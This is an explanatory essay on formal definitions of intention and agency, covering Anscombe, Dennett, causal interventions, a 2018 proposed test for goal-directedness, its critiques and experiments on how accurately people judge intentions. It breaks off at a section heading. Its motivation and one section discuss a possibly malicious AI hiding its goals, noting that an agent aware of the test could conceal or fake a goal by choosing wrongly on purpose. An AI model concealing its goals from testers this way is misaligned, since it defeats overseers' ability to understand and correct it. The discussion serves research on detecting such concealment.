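# Human recognition of agency and what it implies for formal definitions of intention

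## Agency, intention and reliable recognition

Agency is the property of acting towards goals, and an intention is, roughly, the aim an agent has in acting. People routinely attribute both with little effort. They can usually tell that an ant has agency and a rock does not, and they can often tell what another person is trying to do. One argument is that this ability gives us reason to expect simplified mathematical models of intention to be useful. The objection is that a formal definition may capture something other than what people call intention.

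### Agents and goals

An agent is a system with goal-directed behaviour, and a goal is an outcome that the system acts to bring about. Most acts have other effects too. A driver going to work knows that driving wears down the tyres but does not drive for that purpose, so the wear is a side effect. This definition of an agent is deliberately broad, leaving open whether an agent needs a mind and allowing agency to come in degrees, so a thermostat might have very little agency and a person much more.

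Many philosophers tie agency more closely to intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held that an action is something an agent does that was "intentional under some description". On that account a thermostat acts only if something it does is intentional, and few people would say that anything it does is. The qualification about descriptions matters for people too, because the same behaviour can be described in many ways and the agent may be aware of only some of them.

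### Three uses of "intention", and intentionality

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces its subject under three headings: intending to do something later, acting intentionally, and the intention with which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with an author who intends to finish an article by the end of the month, is intentionally typing words, and is typing them with the further intention of writing the article's first sentence. Anscombe thought that all three involve a single concept, and that the temptation to speak of different senses of the word shows how poorly we understand it.

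Still, each use can apply where another does not. Someone may intend to review a book but have done nothing towards it yet. Philosophers call this pure intending, and an observer has no behavior to recognize it from. Someone else may drum on a table intentionally but with no further aim. Anscombe holds that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. A person who replies "I did not know I was doing that" rejects the question, while one who replies "For no particular reason" gives an answer, though a minimal one.

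In Anscombe's best-known case, a man moves his arm up and down, and in doing so works a pump, refills the water supply of a house and poisons the people inside. If he means to poison them, each later description gives the intention in the one before: he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the household. If he instead knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, Anscombe holds that he does not poison them intentionally, because his reply is not among the answers that define intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the opposite verdict on a close variant, in which a man paid to pump carries on after he learns of the poison. It holds that he poisons them intentionally although he neither intends nor desires the harm. The two accounts agree about what the man aimed at but disagree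 about whether doing something intentionally requires aiming at it. A formal definition has to take a side or cover only aims. The argument from recognition mainly concerns aims, so "intention" will mean the aim with which an agent acts unless a narrower sense is stated.

Philosophers also disagree about what an intention is. Most action theorists now treat it as a mental state that explains what the agent does. Anscombe denied that calling an action intentional mentions any extra feature attached to it at the time, and held that the term belongs to a form of description of events. If an intention is an inner state, observers infer it from outward signs and may infer wrongly. On Anscombe's view, observers have less to infer, because a true description of what a man is doing is often also a true description of what he intends. Someone who sees that a neighbour is mowing the lawn has ordinarily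 already seen what the neighbour intends. But watching an action doesn't always reveal the intention. In Anscombe's example of a man pumping poisoned water into a house, a murderer and an indifferent workman may move their arms in exactly the same way.

All three uses are distinct from intentionality, a confusingly similar technical term. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) wrote in *Intentionality* that "intentionality is aboutness." The term comes from the Latin *intendo*, to point or aim at. A belief about icebergs has intentionality, but an iceberg does not. Hopes, fears, perceptions and memories also have it, as do sentences and maps on most accounts. A mental state can be about something that does not exist, as when a person wants a two-ton diamond. An intention has intentionality, since it is about something to be done, but most things with intentionality are not intentions.

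Anscombe's shopping list example shows how intention differs from belief. A man fills his basket from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he takes. The two lists may match word for word. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if a list and the basket disagree, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket. Both lists are about the groceries, but only the shopper's expresses an intention.

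### The physical stance and the intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett tied beliefs and desires to success in prediction. His *True Believers* (1981) describes several strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one works out what the system is made of and what acts on it, then applies the laws of physics. From the design stance, one ignores the physics and assumes that the system will do what its designer intended, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring. From the intentional stance, named for intentionality in the sense just given, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and desires it ought to have given its place in the world and its purpose, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

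In Dennett's example, a Martian and an Earthling predict the same event. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen, and they hear her side of the call. The caller is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks for a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. He assumes that the caller wants the dinner to go well, believes there is no wine in the house, and will act accordingly. The Martian, a perfect physicist who uses only the physical stance, makes the same prediction, but the Earthling's success looks like magic to him, because he has to follow an enormous number of physical interactions to get there, including the braking that averts a collision at an intersection five miles away.

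Dennett argues that a Martian who predicted human behaviour from physics alone, without attributing beliefs and desires, would miss something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone, countless different finger movements and vibrations of the vocal cords would have had the same effect on the market. What these physical events have in common is visible only from the intentional stance. On his view, we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it then works is a matter of fact. He claimed that a system whose behaviour it predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense.

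Successfully predicting something's behaviour from beliefs and desires does not by itself show that it is an agent, or much of one. We could "predict" that a lectern will stay where it is by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett rules the lectern out because we already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. That reason alone would also count against human beings, since the Martian knows in advance what they will do. The difference must therefore lie in the shared pattern, since many different movements amount to ordering shares and nothing comparable is true of the lectern. Lightning is harder to classify. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground and sometimes gets tricked into second-best paths, and this advice helped to protect a water pump. Dennett accepted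 that the strategy works there "at least a little bit".

### Agreement and accuracy

People's reliability at recognising agency can mean either agreement or accuracy. Agreement is the extent to which observers give the same judgment, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the extent to which their judgments match an independent record of what the agent intended or was built to do.

Suppose everyone in a village sees a thunderstorm as angry and its lightning as an attack. They agree completely but are wrong, because a storm has no anger and attacks nobody. Each of them has made a false alarm, a judgment that agency or intention is present when it is not. Adding more villagers would not improve their accuracy, since they all err in the same direction.

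The example has real parallels. In *Supernatural Explanations Across the Globe Are More Common for Natural Than Social*, Jackson, Wilbanks and colleagues searched ethnographies for explanations that appealed to gods, spirits, witches and the like. The Cayapa, for example, attributed lightning to the sword of a Thunder spirit. The published study found supernatural explanations of natural hazards in 90% of its 114 societies, according to Scimex's *We're more likely to invoke the supernatural to explain natural events*. That figure doesn't measure agreement within each society. The preprint counted an explanation as common if people widely acknowledged it, even if not everyone did. Believing that a witch sent a storm also differs from believing that the storm itself has a temper. Still, the finding shows that whole communities can share a mistaken attribution of agency.

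The study's own method illustrates the distinction a second time. Two research assistants coded the first 20 societies separately until their codes matched well enough, with an average above 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is good practice. It also measures agreement only: two assistants who misread the same passage in the same way would have scored just as high. (One of the researchers then checked every coding decision, which is a step towards accuracy.)

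When two observers give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 40 cases out of 100, their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 80%. High agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, however, because observers who agree can both be wrong.

Whether the argument from recognition needs people's judgments to agree or to be accurate depends on what the model is for. A model of how people judge can be built on agreement, and would correctly predict, for example, that villagers will call a storm angry. A model meant to find out what a system is really aiming at needs accurate judgments, or at least some way to tell which ones are accurate.

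Measuring accuracy requires a record to check against, and good records are not always available. For a person, the obvious record is what he says he intends, but Anscombe, discussing her pump example, asked whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. For an artefact, the obvious record is its design. Dennett and Haugeland describe a vending machine built to accept American quarters and then installed in Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, coins of the same weight, size and metal. Accepting an American quarter is now a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. A judgment about what the machine is for could match the factory's record but not the present owner's purpose, so anyone who reports accuracy should say which record they used.

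### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

The murderer and the indifferent workman at the pump make the same movements with the same result. They differ in what they would have done in other circumstances, for instance if the water had been clean. Several formal definitions of intention build on this idea using causal models.

A causal model consists of variables and a specification of how each depends on its direct causes. As a graph, it has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with three variables. On 20% of days, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency (K) that she cannot detect. It tends to make her eat a banana (B) on the way to work and to give her a migraine (M). The graph has arrows from K to B and from K to M, but none between B and M. On days when she has the deficiency, she has a 0.9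 chance of eating a banana and, independently, a 0.9 chance of a migraine. On other days, each chance is 0.1.

Take 1,000 such days. On 200 of them she is deficient, and she eats a banana on 180 of these. On the other 800 she eats one on 80. That makes 260 banana days, and 170 of them bring a migraine (162 of the 180 and 8 of the 80). So someone who merely observes that Cheryl has eaten a banana should put the chance of a migraine at about 0.65:

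P(M = 1 | B = 1) ≈ 0.65

An intervention sets a variable from outside. It overrides whatever normally determines that variable and leaves the rest of the model as it was, which in the graph means deleting the arrows that point into it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this with the operator "do". If a friend hands Cheryl a banana every morning and sees that she eats it, the banana no longer carries any information about her potassium. She is still deficient on 200 days in 1,000, with 180 migraines, and not deficient on 800, with 80:

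P(M = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.26

The answer for do(B = 0) is also 0.26, because bananas have no effect on her migraines. Although a friend intervenes in this story, an intervention is any suitably independent causal process, with "no essential connection with human action", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. This matters here because a definition of intention that relied on interventions would be circular if every intervention already involved an agent with an intention.

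A counterfactual says what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Unlike an ordinary intervention, it uses evidence from the actual world, where nobody intervened, to answer a question about a hypothetical world where somebody did. Suppose that Cheryl ate a banana this morning and now has a migraine. To find out whether she would have had the migraine without the banana, one removes the banana and keeps everything about this morning that it does not affect, including her potassium level. No arrow runs from B to M, so she would still have the migraine with probability 1. By contrast, the probability of a migraine is about 0.12 if one only observes that she did not eat a banana, and 0.26 if someone stops her from eating one on a morning about which nothing else is known.

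The graph and the probabilities are not enough to answer other counterfactuals. If Cheryl was deficient today and has a migraine, we might ask how likely she would have been to have it with normal potassium. She may get a migraine on one day in ten whatever her potassium, and on eight days in ten only if she is deficient. The answer is then one in nine, or about 0.11. Alternatively, she may get a migraine on nine days in ten only if she is deficient, and on the tenth only if she is not, which makes the answer 0. Both mechanisms give a migraine probability of 0.9 with deficiency and 0.1 without it, so no amount of data on how often deficiency and migraine occur together, and no trial that set her potassium at random, could distinguish them.

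## A simple test for intention and the argument from human recognition

In a post dated 10 July 2018, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed a test for intention that uses interventions and counterfactuals. He called it the Intentional Agency Experiment, although it is a definition in the form of a procedure, and he later wondered whether "experiment" was the wrong word. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the post among 28 by attendees of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) summer fellows programme, who had one day to write up ideas they had been thinking about. The post is so short for that reason, and much of the detail is in Gietelink Oldenziel's replies to comments.

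He was motivated by the case of a hyperintelligent and possibly malicious AI system with every reason to hide its goals. To discern such a system's intentions, we would first need to know what it means for an agent to work towards a goal. He starts by comparing an ant with a rock. A sceptic can say that ants go towards sugar and rocks go down, and that there is no intrinsic difference between the goal of eating sweets and the goal of minimising gravitational energy. He answers that an intention is a pattern of counterfactuals about what the agent would do if its chosen means were going to fail.

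### How the test works

The tester needs a causal model of the world, a goal G and a list of actions that the agent, R, could take. G is a condition on one of the model's variables, for example that it equals 10. For each action a, the model gives P(G | do(a)), the probability that G is met if R performs a. The "do" means that only the action's effects count, as in the case of Cheryl's bananas.

R begins by choosing an action. If another action would have made G more likely, the tester concludes that R does not have the goal G, and the test ends. If R has chosen the best action, the tester tells R that this action would now fail (P(G | A₁) = 0 in the post's notation) and lets R choose again. If R then picks the best remaining action, the tester says that this one would fail too, and they continue until R chooses wrongly or runs out of actions.

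Each round that R passes adds a degree of agency. The scale runs from a rock, which has no possible actions, through an ant, which might pass some of the rounds, to humans and beyond. Working with degrees is practical because it doesn't require an agreed definition. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, note that philosophers have long sought necessary and sufficient conditions for goal-directedness without reaching a consensus, and they postpone that search and use quantitative measures instead.

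Suppose R is a delivery robot and G is that a parcel reaches the third floor. R can take the lift (which succeeds with probability 0.9), take the ramp (0.6), or hand the parcel to a passer-by (0.2). One robot takes the lift. When it learns the lift would fail, it takes the ramp, and when it learns the ramp would fail too, it turns to the passer-by, so it passes all three rounds. A second robot also starts with the lift, but when it learns the lift would fail, it takes the lift anyway. The test ends there, with one round passed. Perhaps somebody built this robot to ride in lifts, and moving the parcel is only a side effect.

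A full pass is stronger evidence when there are more actions to choose from. With three actions, a robot that chose at random among those still open would pass the first round one time in three and the second round half the time. It would always pass the third, because only one action would be left, so it would pass the whole test one time in six. With ten actions, it would pass one time in 3,628,800.

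The post doesn't settle what to conclude about the lift-riding robot. It says that an agent that fails the first round lacks the goal, but it says only that the test stops if the agent fails a later round. The robot therefore keeps one round's worth of agency for a delivery it was not trying to make. Anscombe's indifferent workman would get the same score. If pumping is the most likely of his possible actions to poison the household, he passes the first round, like the murderer. If both men then learn in the second round that pumping would not poison anybody, the murderer looks for another method, while the workman keeps pumping. An agent can thus pass the first round even though G is only a side effect of its actions.

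The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a similar criterion, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) quotes. An agent intends those effects whose absence would, as she sees it when she acts, make her action a failure. Duff's criterion also distinguishes the murderer from the workman, since clean water would make only the murderer's pumping a failure. But it concerns how the agent regards the action, whereas Gietelink Oldenziel's test concerns what the agent does next. A would-be murderer who gave up as soon as he heard that the water was clean would have intended the poisoning by Duff's criterion, but he would not get past the second round of Gietelink Oldenziel's test.

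### Telling an agent that its action will fail

The information that an action would fail must not change the agent's other beliefs. If a real robot learned that the lift would fail, it might infer a power cut. If the door to the ramp is electric, the robot might then lower the ramp's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.1 and turn to the passer-by, whose chance is still 0.2. That would be sensible for a robot that wanted to deliver the parcel, but the tester would mark it as wrong. To exclude such inferences, Gietelink Oldenziel asks us to imagine that R carries out the action and an omnipotent being prevents G at the last possible moment. He admits that even a person will usually infer more than this from the information, and that agents often cannot consider such a clean counterfactual.

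An ant can't consider it in any form, so the tester has to change the ant's surroundings. To find out whether an ant is seeking sugar or walking at random, we can check whether it moves towards the sugar, then block its route and see whether it tries to get round the obstacle. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that this is how we test for agency in real life.

The idea is much older than the post. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes a passage in which William James compared Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. With nothing in the way, Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings. The filings stay pressed against a card placed between them and the magnet, whereas Romeo soon finds a way over or round a wall. James explained that the lover has a fixed end and can vary his path indefinitely, while the filings have a fixed path that may or may not lead to the end.

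An obstacle is only a rough substitute for the counterfactual. In a reply to a comment, Gietelink Oldenziel says that if the ant overcomes the obstacle, we should conclude that the obstacle failed to implement P(G | A) = 0, not that the ant chose a different action. This seems to conflict with his own example, in which going round the obstacle was supposed to be the sign of agency. Whether the ant has done something different depends on how finely we divide up its actions. If the action was "take the left-hand path", an ant that goes round by the right has switched to its next best option. If the action was "walk to the sugar", the ant has done the same thing and the obstacle only slowed it down. The test therefore needs a list of actions before it can give a result, and we can't get that list by watching the ant.

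### Two goals with the same result

A robot can pass every round while pursuing a goal other than G. Let H be the goal that the recipient signs for the parcel on the third floor, and suppose that the recipient is there half the time, regardless of how the parcel arrives.

| Action | Parcel reaches the third floor (G) | Recipient signs for it there (H) |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Ramp | 0.6 | 0.30 |
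| Passer-by | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The actions rank the same under both goals. Nobody can sign for a parcel that has not arrived, so news that the lift would fail to deliver it matters just as much to a robot that wants the signature. Both robots turn first to the lift, then to the ramp, then to the passer-by, so a tester looking for G would conclude that both robots have it.

Two goals give the same result throughout only if they rank the actions alike and the news that an action would fail for one goal counts equally against it for the other. Suppose a third robot wants to keep its wheels clean, and its chances of doing so are also 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It starts with the lift like the others. But a failed delivery doesn't affect its wheels, so it takes the lift again and stops after one round.

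A second run of the test, with H as the goal, would separate the first two robots. The tester would say that the lift would still deliver the parcel but that nobody would sign for it. The robot that wants only delivery would stay with the lift, and the one that wants the signature would switch to the ramp. But the signature may be a means to something else, such as payment, which would need another run. A tester can also test only for goals he has thought of. At best, a full pass shows that R wants G or something that depends on G.

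### Rocks, ants and thermostats

A commenter called Vaniver asked how the test distinguishes the ant from the rock. Wherever we release a rock in a bowl, it behaves as though it wanted to follow a particular path to the bottom. It doesn't rush to the bottom and stop, so its goal would have to be more complicated than getting there as fast as possible and staying there. But the test has no rule against complicated goals.

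The rock is excluded because it has no possible actions, but Vaniver pointed out that the test does not establish this. The test records what R does and checks whether that fits the best way of reaching a goal. A rock that can only roll down the bowl looks exactly like a rock that could float but decides to roll. Vaniver thought that we use our knowledge of physics and machinery to infer that the rock could not have floated, because we see no actuators (parts that could lift it). Vaniver also considered that we might treat some matter as passive and call other matter active when it behaves very differently under the same physical laws, but thought that this distinction becomes troublesome on close inspection.

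A later formal method has the same difficulty. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, start from the best and worst policies for reaching an outcome, where a policy is a rule that selects an action in every situation. They call the gap between the two probabilities the scope of agency. An agent's intention-quotient is then its position within the gap:

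intention-quotient = (P(agent's policy) − P(worst policy)) / (P(best policy) − P(worst policy))

Here each P is the probability that the policy reaches the outcome. If we treat each of the delivery robot's three actions as a policy, its scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Taking the lift scores 1, taking the ramp scores (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7 ≈ 0.57, and turning to the passer-by scores 0.

For a rock that can only roll, the best and worst policies are the same, so the scope is zero and the method returns "not enough evidence." That is sensible, but it works only because we left floating off the list. If we add it, so that rolling reaches the bottom with probability 1 and floating with probability 0, the scope becomes 1 and the rolling rock gets a perfect intention-quotient. Somebody has to decide which policies belong in the comparison. In an example about a car that hits a pedestrian, Cano Córdoba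 and colleagues leave out policies under which the car drives unreasonably slowly, such as stopping when no other road user is near.

Gietelink Oldenziel accepted that a set of actions makes sense only within some framework. In a suitably deterministic description, he wrote, even a human has no actions. The test needs a coarse-grained model of the world that omits enough detail to allow actions and counterfactuals. Ordering shares, in Dennett's stockbroker example, is an action in this sense. Actions, in his sense, are what an agent would choose when asked to consider a hypothetical situation. A rock balanced on a mountain peak has an uncertain future, since it might fall either way, but it has no possible actions because it cannot be asked.

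He noted that nobody can ask an ant either, which creates a problem for his scale. If having actions requires an ability to consider hypotheticals, the ant belongs at the bottom with the rock, but the post put it higher. Vaniver suggested a way to distinguish them. Unlike a rock, an ant has sensors, so we can vary what reaches them and ask whether the ant would have behaved differently. The tester then considers the hypotheticals, and the ant only has to respond to them.

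The thermostat is harder to place because it responds to changed inputs, as the ant does, by switching the heating according to the state of the room, but it doesn't consider alternatives. Vaniver thought that if considering alternatives is what counts, we would be right to regard a thermostat as having no actions, even though it is more reactive than a rock. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) similarly claims that most people would not call a thermostat a true agent because it "merely reacts". The paper also argues that an external constraint can stop a body from carrying out what the brain intends without reducing the brain's capacity for agency. A prisoner in chains may be able to make no more movements than a rock, so counting the actions available at that moment would class the two together. Looking for actuators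 works better, since the prisoner still has muscles.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, generalise the point about coarse-grained models and claim that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference. On the account they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice. We could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. We could also say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, we need a principle from outside the system's behaviour. One candidate is Dennett's, which is to consider how useful it is to describe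 the system as having the goal.

If they are right, every test of agency would rely on a framework, so this reliance is not a special defect of Gietelink Oldenziel's test. But two testers with different frames could then get different results for the same thermostat without either making a mistake. Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to future work.

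### From choice to goal

Another commenter, gworley, challenged the verdict in the first round. The post says that if R does not choose the best action for G, R does not have the goal G, and gworley did not think this follows. Suppose a robot wants to deliver the parcel but wrongly believes the lift is out of order. It takes the ramp, and the tester concludes that delivery is not its goal. Or suppose it knows the lift is better but also wants to save its battery, and the ramp uses less power. Choosing the ramp shows that the robot lacks G only if we also assume, roughly, that it knows the probabilities in the model, always picks the action with the highest one, and has no other goal that affects its choice.

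gworley thought the post left an assumption of this sort unstated, possibly one about how R operates, which is what the test was meant to discover. gworley guessed that the project would run into something like a no-free-lunch theorem, a proof that no method can succeed without assumptions, and linked to a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann on inferring the preferences of irrational agents.

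To allow for agents that are ignorant, irrational or short of computing power, the post suggests continuing the test if R's choice is close to the best, and giving R a set time to think. With a margin of 0.3, the robot that was wrong about the lift would pass the first round by taking the ramp, but so would a robot that preferred ramps and cared nothing about the parcel. A wider margin would pass more agents that have the goal but make mistakes, but also more agents that lack it.

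No choice of margin makes the test reliable if R is trying to deceive the tester. The post says only that the model breaks if R knows about the test. An agent can hide a goal by making one wrong choice in the first round. Our delivery robot could choose the ramp, be judged not to want the parcel upstairs, and still have a 0.6 chance of getting it there. It could also fake a goal if it can work out how that goal would rank the actions. This hardly matters for an ant, but the post began with an agent that has a strong incentive to conceal its intentions, and the concession excludes that case.

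### The argument from recognition

In his answer to gworley, Gietelink Oldenziel said that it is almost certainly impossible to prove that a mathematical model always applies to the real world. He took gworley's main worry to be that there might be very general impossibility theorems that cover every implementation of every theoretical model of agency. He thought such theorems were possible but unlikely, because "in the real world humans are able to discern agency." He added that there were no doubt many hidden assumptions, but that they should not stop us from trying to understand intention and agency in highly simplified situations.

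The argument from recognition spells this out:

1. People reliably discern agency.
2. So no impossibility result rules out discerning it.
3. What people do when they discern agency can be approximated by something simpler.
4. So simplified models of agency and intention are worth building.

He states the first step explicitly. The second is slightly stronger than what he wrote, since he only called a general impossibility theorem unlikely. He leaves the third unstated, but the argument needs it. People might discern agency by a process so complicated, or so dependent on years of living among other agents, that no simple model comes close to it. Discerning agency would then be possible, but simplified models might still be hopeless.

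The move from the first step to the second relies on the principle that whatever happens is possible. If people tell agents from other things using only certain evidence, then no theorem that rules this out can apply to them. "Reliably" has to mean accurately here, since villagers who agree that a storm is angry have not discerned anything. People also have to be using only the evidence that the theorem covers. A theorem that behaviour alone never reveals whether something is an agent could be true even if people were very accurate, because they might also look for legs and muscles, as Vaniver suggested, or already know a lot about ants.

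The reply also shifts from intention to agency, although gworley had objected to an inference about a particular goal. A person may easily see that both delivery robots are pursuing some goal without knowing which one intends to get the signature. If people can recognise agency but not intentions, the argument supports only simplified models of agency. To support models of intention as well, it would have to start from the claim that people can recognise intentions.

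The conclusion that simplified models are worth building is modest. It could be true even if every model so far, including the Intentional Agency Experiment, had serious faults. It could also be true if the argument's first step were false, since a model might be most useful where people's own judgment is poor. In that case the argument would fail, but its conclusion would still need a separate assessment.

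### The mismatch objection

The mismatch objection is that a formal definition of intention may not agree with people's intuitions about intention. Gietelink Oldenziel stated it himself in his exchange with gworley. He said the post stipulates that an agent that makes the wrong first choice does not have the goal, because the post's purpose is to define intention. The definition might not match gworley's intuitions, he said, but nobody can reject the conclusion inside the model. He looked forward to a more sophisticated model with subtler distinctions, and he compared objections to his idealisation with objections to Galileo's results that appeal to air resistance.

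This reply is correct as a point about definitions. If having the goal G means, among other things, choosing the best action for G in the first round, then the robot that was wrong about the lift does not have the goal of delivering the parcel. But most people would probably say the robot was trying to deliver it. They would be using "goal" in its ordinary sense, so they would not be contradicting the model.

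This matters for the argument from recognition, because people presumably recognise agency and intention in the ordinary sense. If the definition captures something else, their success is not evidence that anybody can detect what the definition captures, or that the definition closely approximates what they recognise. Gietelink Oldenziel's two answers to gworley are therefore in tension. In one he relies on people's ability to recognise agency, and in the other he says that their intuitions cannot overturn a result inside the model. He can hold both if the definition and ordinary judgment agree in most of the cases that matter, which evidence could show.

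### What evidence would bear on each step

Testing whether people discern agency reliably requires cases with an independent record of which things are agents. An experimenter could program one dot to chase another across a screen and a third to wander at random, then ask observers which dot is chasing. The experimenter has to count false alarms as well as correct detections, because an observer who sees agency everywhere never misses an agent. Testing whether people recognize goals requires separate trials, in which several agents all clearly pursue goals but their goals differ.

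The second step is partly mathematical. It would require comparing the assumptions of each impossibility theorem with the information that human observers have. An experiment could help by showing observers only moving dots, which removes extra information such as bodies to inspect or familiar species to recognise. If observers still do much better than chance, then a theorem about behaviour alone must allow for whatever assumptions they bring to the task.

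To test the third step, researchers could fit a simple model to people's judgments of some scenes and use it to predict their judgments of new ones. Fitting the original scenes would prove little, since a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost anything. Researchers should also compare the model's answers with the independent record, because a model that reproduces people's judgments will also reproduce their mistakes. If the model is meant to predict what an agent will do when its circumstances change, it should do so better than a model that doesn't use goals.

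Testing the mismatch objection requires cases where the definition gives a clear result and people can be asked for their own judgment. One case is the robot that took the ramp because it was wrong about the lift. By the definition, it did not have the goal of delivering the parcel. Another is the workman who would go on pumping clean water. He passes one round of the test for an intention to poison the household, and a survey could ask whether people attribute even that degree of intention to him.

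## How accurately people recognise agency and intention

The argument from recognition starts from the claim that people recognise agency accurately. Experimenters can test this by assigning an agent's intention in advance and comparing observers' answers with it.

### Six intentions and two arrowheads

In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005), pairs of adults in Berlin played a computer game from separate rooms. Each player used a mouse to steer an arrowhead around an otherwise empty screen. The experimenters told them which of six interactions to produce: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. The software gave the arrowheads momentum and a top speed, so they moved more like bodies than cursors.

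Twelve other German adults, who did not know how the clips had been made, watched 40-second recordings and chose one of the six labels for each. They were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They did best on chasing (88%) and courting (85%) and worst on guarding (63%) and playing (65%). They mistook guarding for playing in 12 of 48 cases and following for chasing in 7 of 48, but never confused chasing with courting, although one arrowhead approaches the other in both.

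Some of their answers were also more reliable than others. They were right 38 of the 40 times they answered "following" (95%), but only 31 of the 56 times they answered "playing" (55%).

Barrett and colleagues made the task easier for children. They cut the clips to 20 seconds, replaced the arrowheads with dots, left out courting and guarding, and asked each time which of two labels fitted, so a guess would be right half the time. Three-year-olds did no better than guessing. Four-year-olds were right 64% of the time and five-year-olds 63%. The children were especially poor at recognising chasing, at 40%, perhaps because many did not know *verfolgen*, the German word the experimenters used for it. Forty German adults scored 80% on the same task.

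The researchers then showed the dots to 23 Shuar adults in a village in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shuar live by hunting and gardening. These villagers had seen computers in town but had almost never used one, and many were surprised to see dots moving on the screen. They judged the dots correctly 79% of the time. The two groups also made similar mistakes, with "playing" the most common wrong answer in both, followed by "chasing". The observers therefore probably did not rely on conventions specific to Berlin, but the researchers call their conclusion about universality tentative because they compared only two cultures.

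### Clips chosen for clarity

These figures come from players who wanted observers to understand them. The experimenters asked the players to move in a way that a third party could easily categorise, and a judge in another room tried to name each interaction. For each correct answer, the judge and both players earned one Deutschmark, then worth about 50 US cents. They also learned the result at once, so they could improve with practice. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that one could view the experiment as a communication task. A real pursuer usually has no reason to make the pursuit obvious and may have good reason to hide it.

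The researchers also kept only the 24 clips that judges had identified most accurately in pretests, out of 240 that ten groups had produced (40 of each interaction). The 75% is therefore the accuracy on the clearest tenth of the material. In an earlier version, in which the players received more specific instructions and no payments for being readable, observers reached only 49%, which is still almost three times chance. We can't attribute the whole difference to the payments, because the instructions also changed.

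Every clip also showed one of the six interactions, and the observers knew which six were possible. They couldn't answer "none of these", and no clip showed an arrowhead drifting aimlessly. The experiment therefore tests whether people can tell one intention from another when they already know there is one, not whether they can tell an agent from a non-agent.

People may also recognise a typical way of pursuing an aim but miss the same aim when an agent pursues it differently. In the Berlin clips, chasers moved at an average of 740 pixels per second and followers at 137, so an observer might easily mistake a slow, patient pursuer for a follower. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing*, Gao, Newman and Scholl (2009) programmed one shape, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among other moving shapes, and varied how far the wolf could stray from heading straight at the sheep. Observers could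 see the chase when the wolf headed almost directly for the sheep. When it strayed further, they could not readily see that it was still pursuing the sheep. The researchers compared this less direct pursuit to stalking.

### Programmed agents

Programmed agents have another advantage over human players, since they can pursue their goals without trying to look a certain way to observers. *Intentions in virtual environments*, from the American graduate training programme IGERT, describes a virtual world of such agents built by a group at Rutgers University that included Peter Pantelis. At any moment each agent was attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food, and the program recorded which. Observers named the right state 52% of the time, about twice what guessing would give.

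This is well below 75%, but the task was harder in some respects. The agents kept changing state, so observers had to notice each change as well as name the new state. In another version, observers made up their own categories, and the times when they saw an agent's behaviour change correlated with the real changes. This suggests that people can pick up some of the structure of goal-directed behaviour without a list of possible answers.

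Pantelis and Feldman (2010) used no labels in their earlier study, *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*. They made twelve agents, each controlled by six randomly chosen numbers. Each number set how strongly the agent accelerated towards or away from its nearest neighbour within a certain range of distances. Eight students watched 220 short scenes and judged in each whether a white triangle behaved more like the red triangles or the blue ones.

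The students disagreed so much that few of their sets of similarity judgments obviously correlated with one another. But when Pantelis and Feldman combined the judgments into a two-dimensional map of the agents, one dimension correlated strongly (−0.80) with one of the six numbers, the one that controlled how an agent reacted to a neighbour between 10 and 17.5 body lengths away. The pooled judgments therefore held accurate information about how the agents worked, presumably because some of the individual errors cancelled out.

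In a follow-up, seven students rated the same agents from hostile to friendly. These ratings can't be checked for accuracy against the program, because it contains accelerations and distances but nothing that represents hostility. An agent that always rushes at its neighbours may look aggressive or merely curious. The ratings can still help show what makes an agent seem hostile.

### Heider and Simmel's moving shapes

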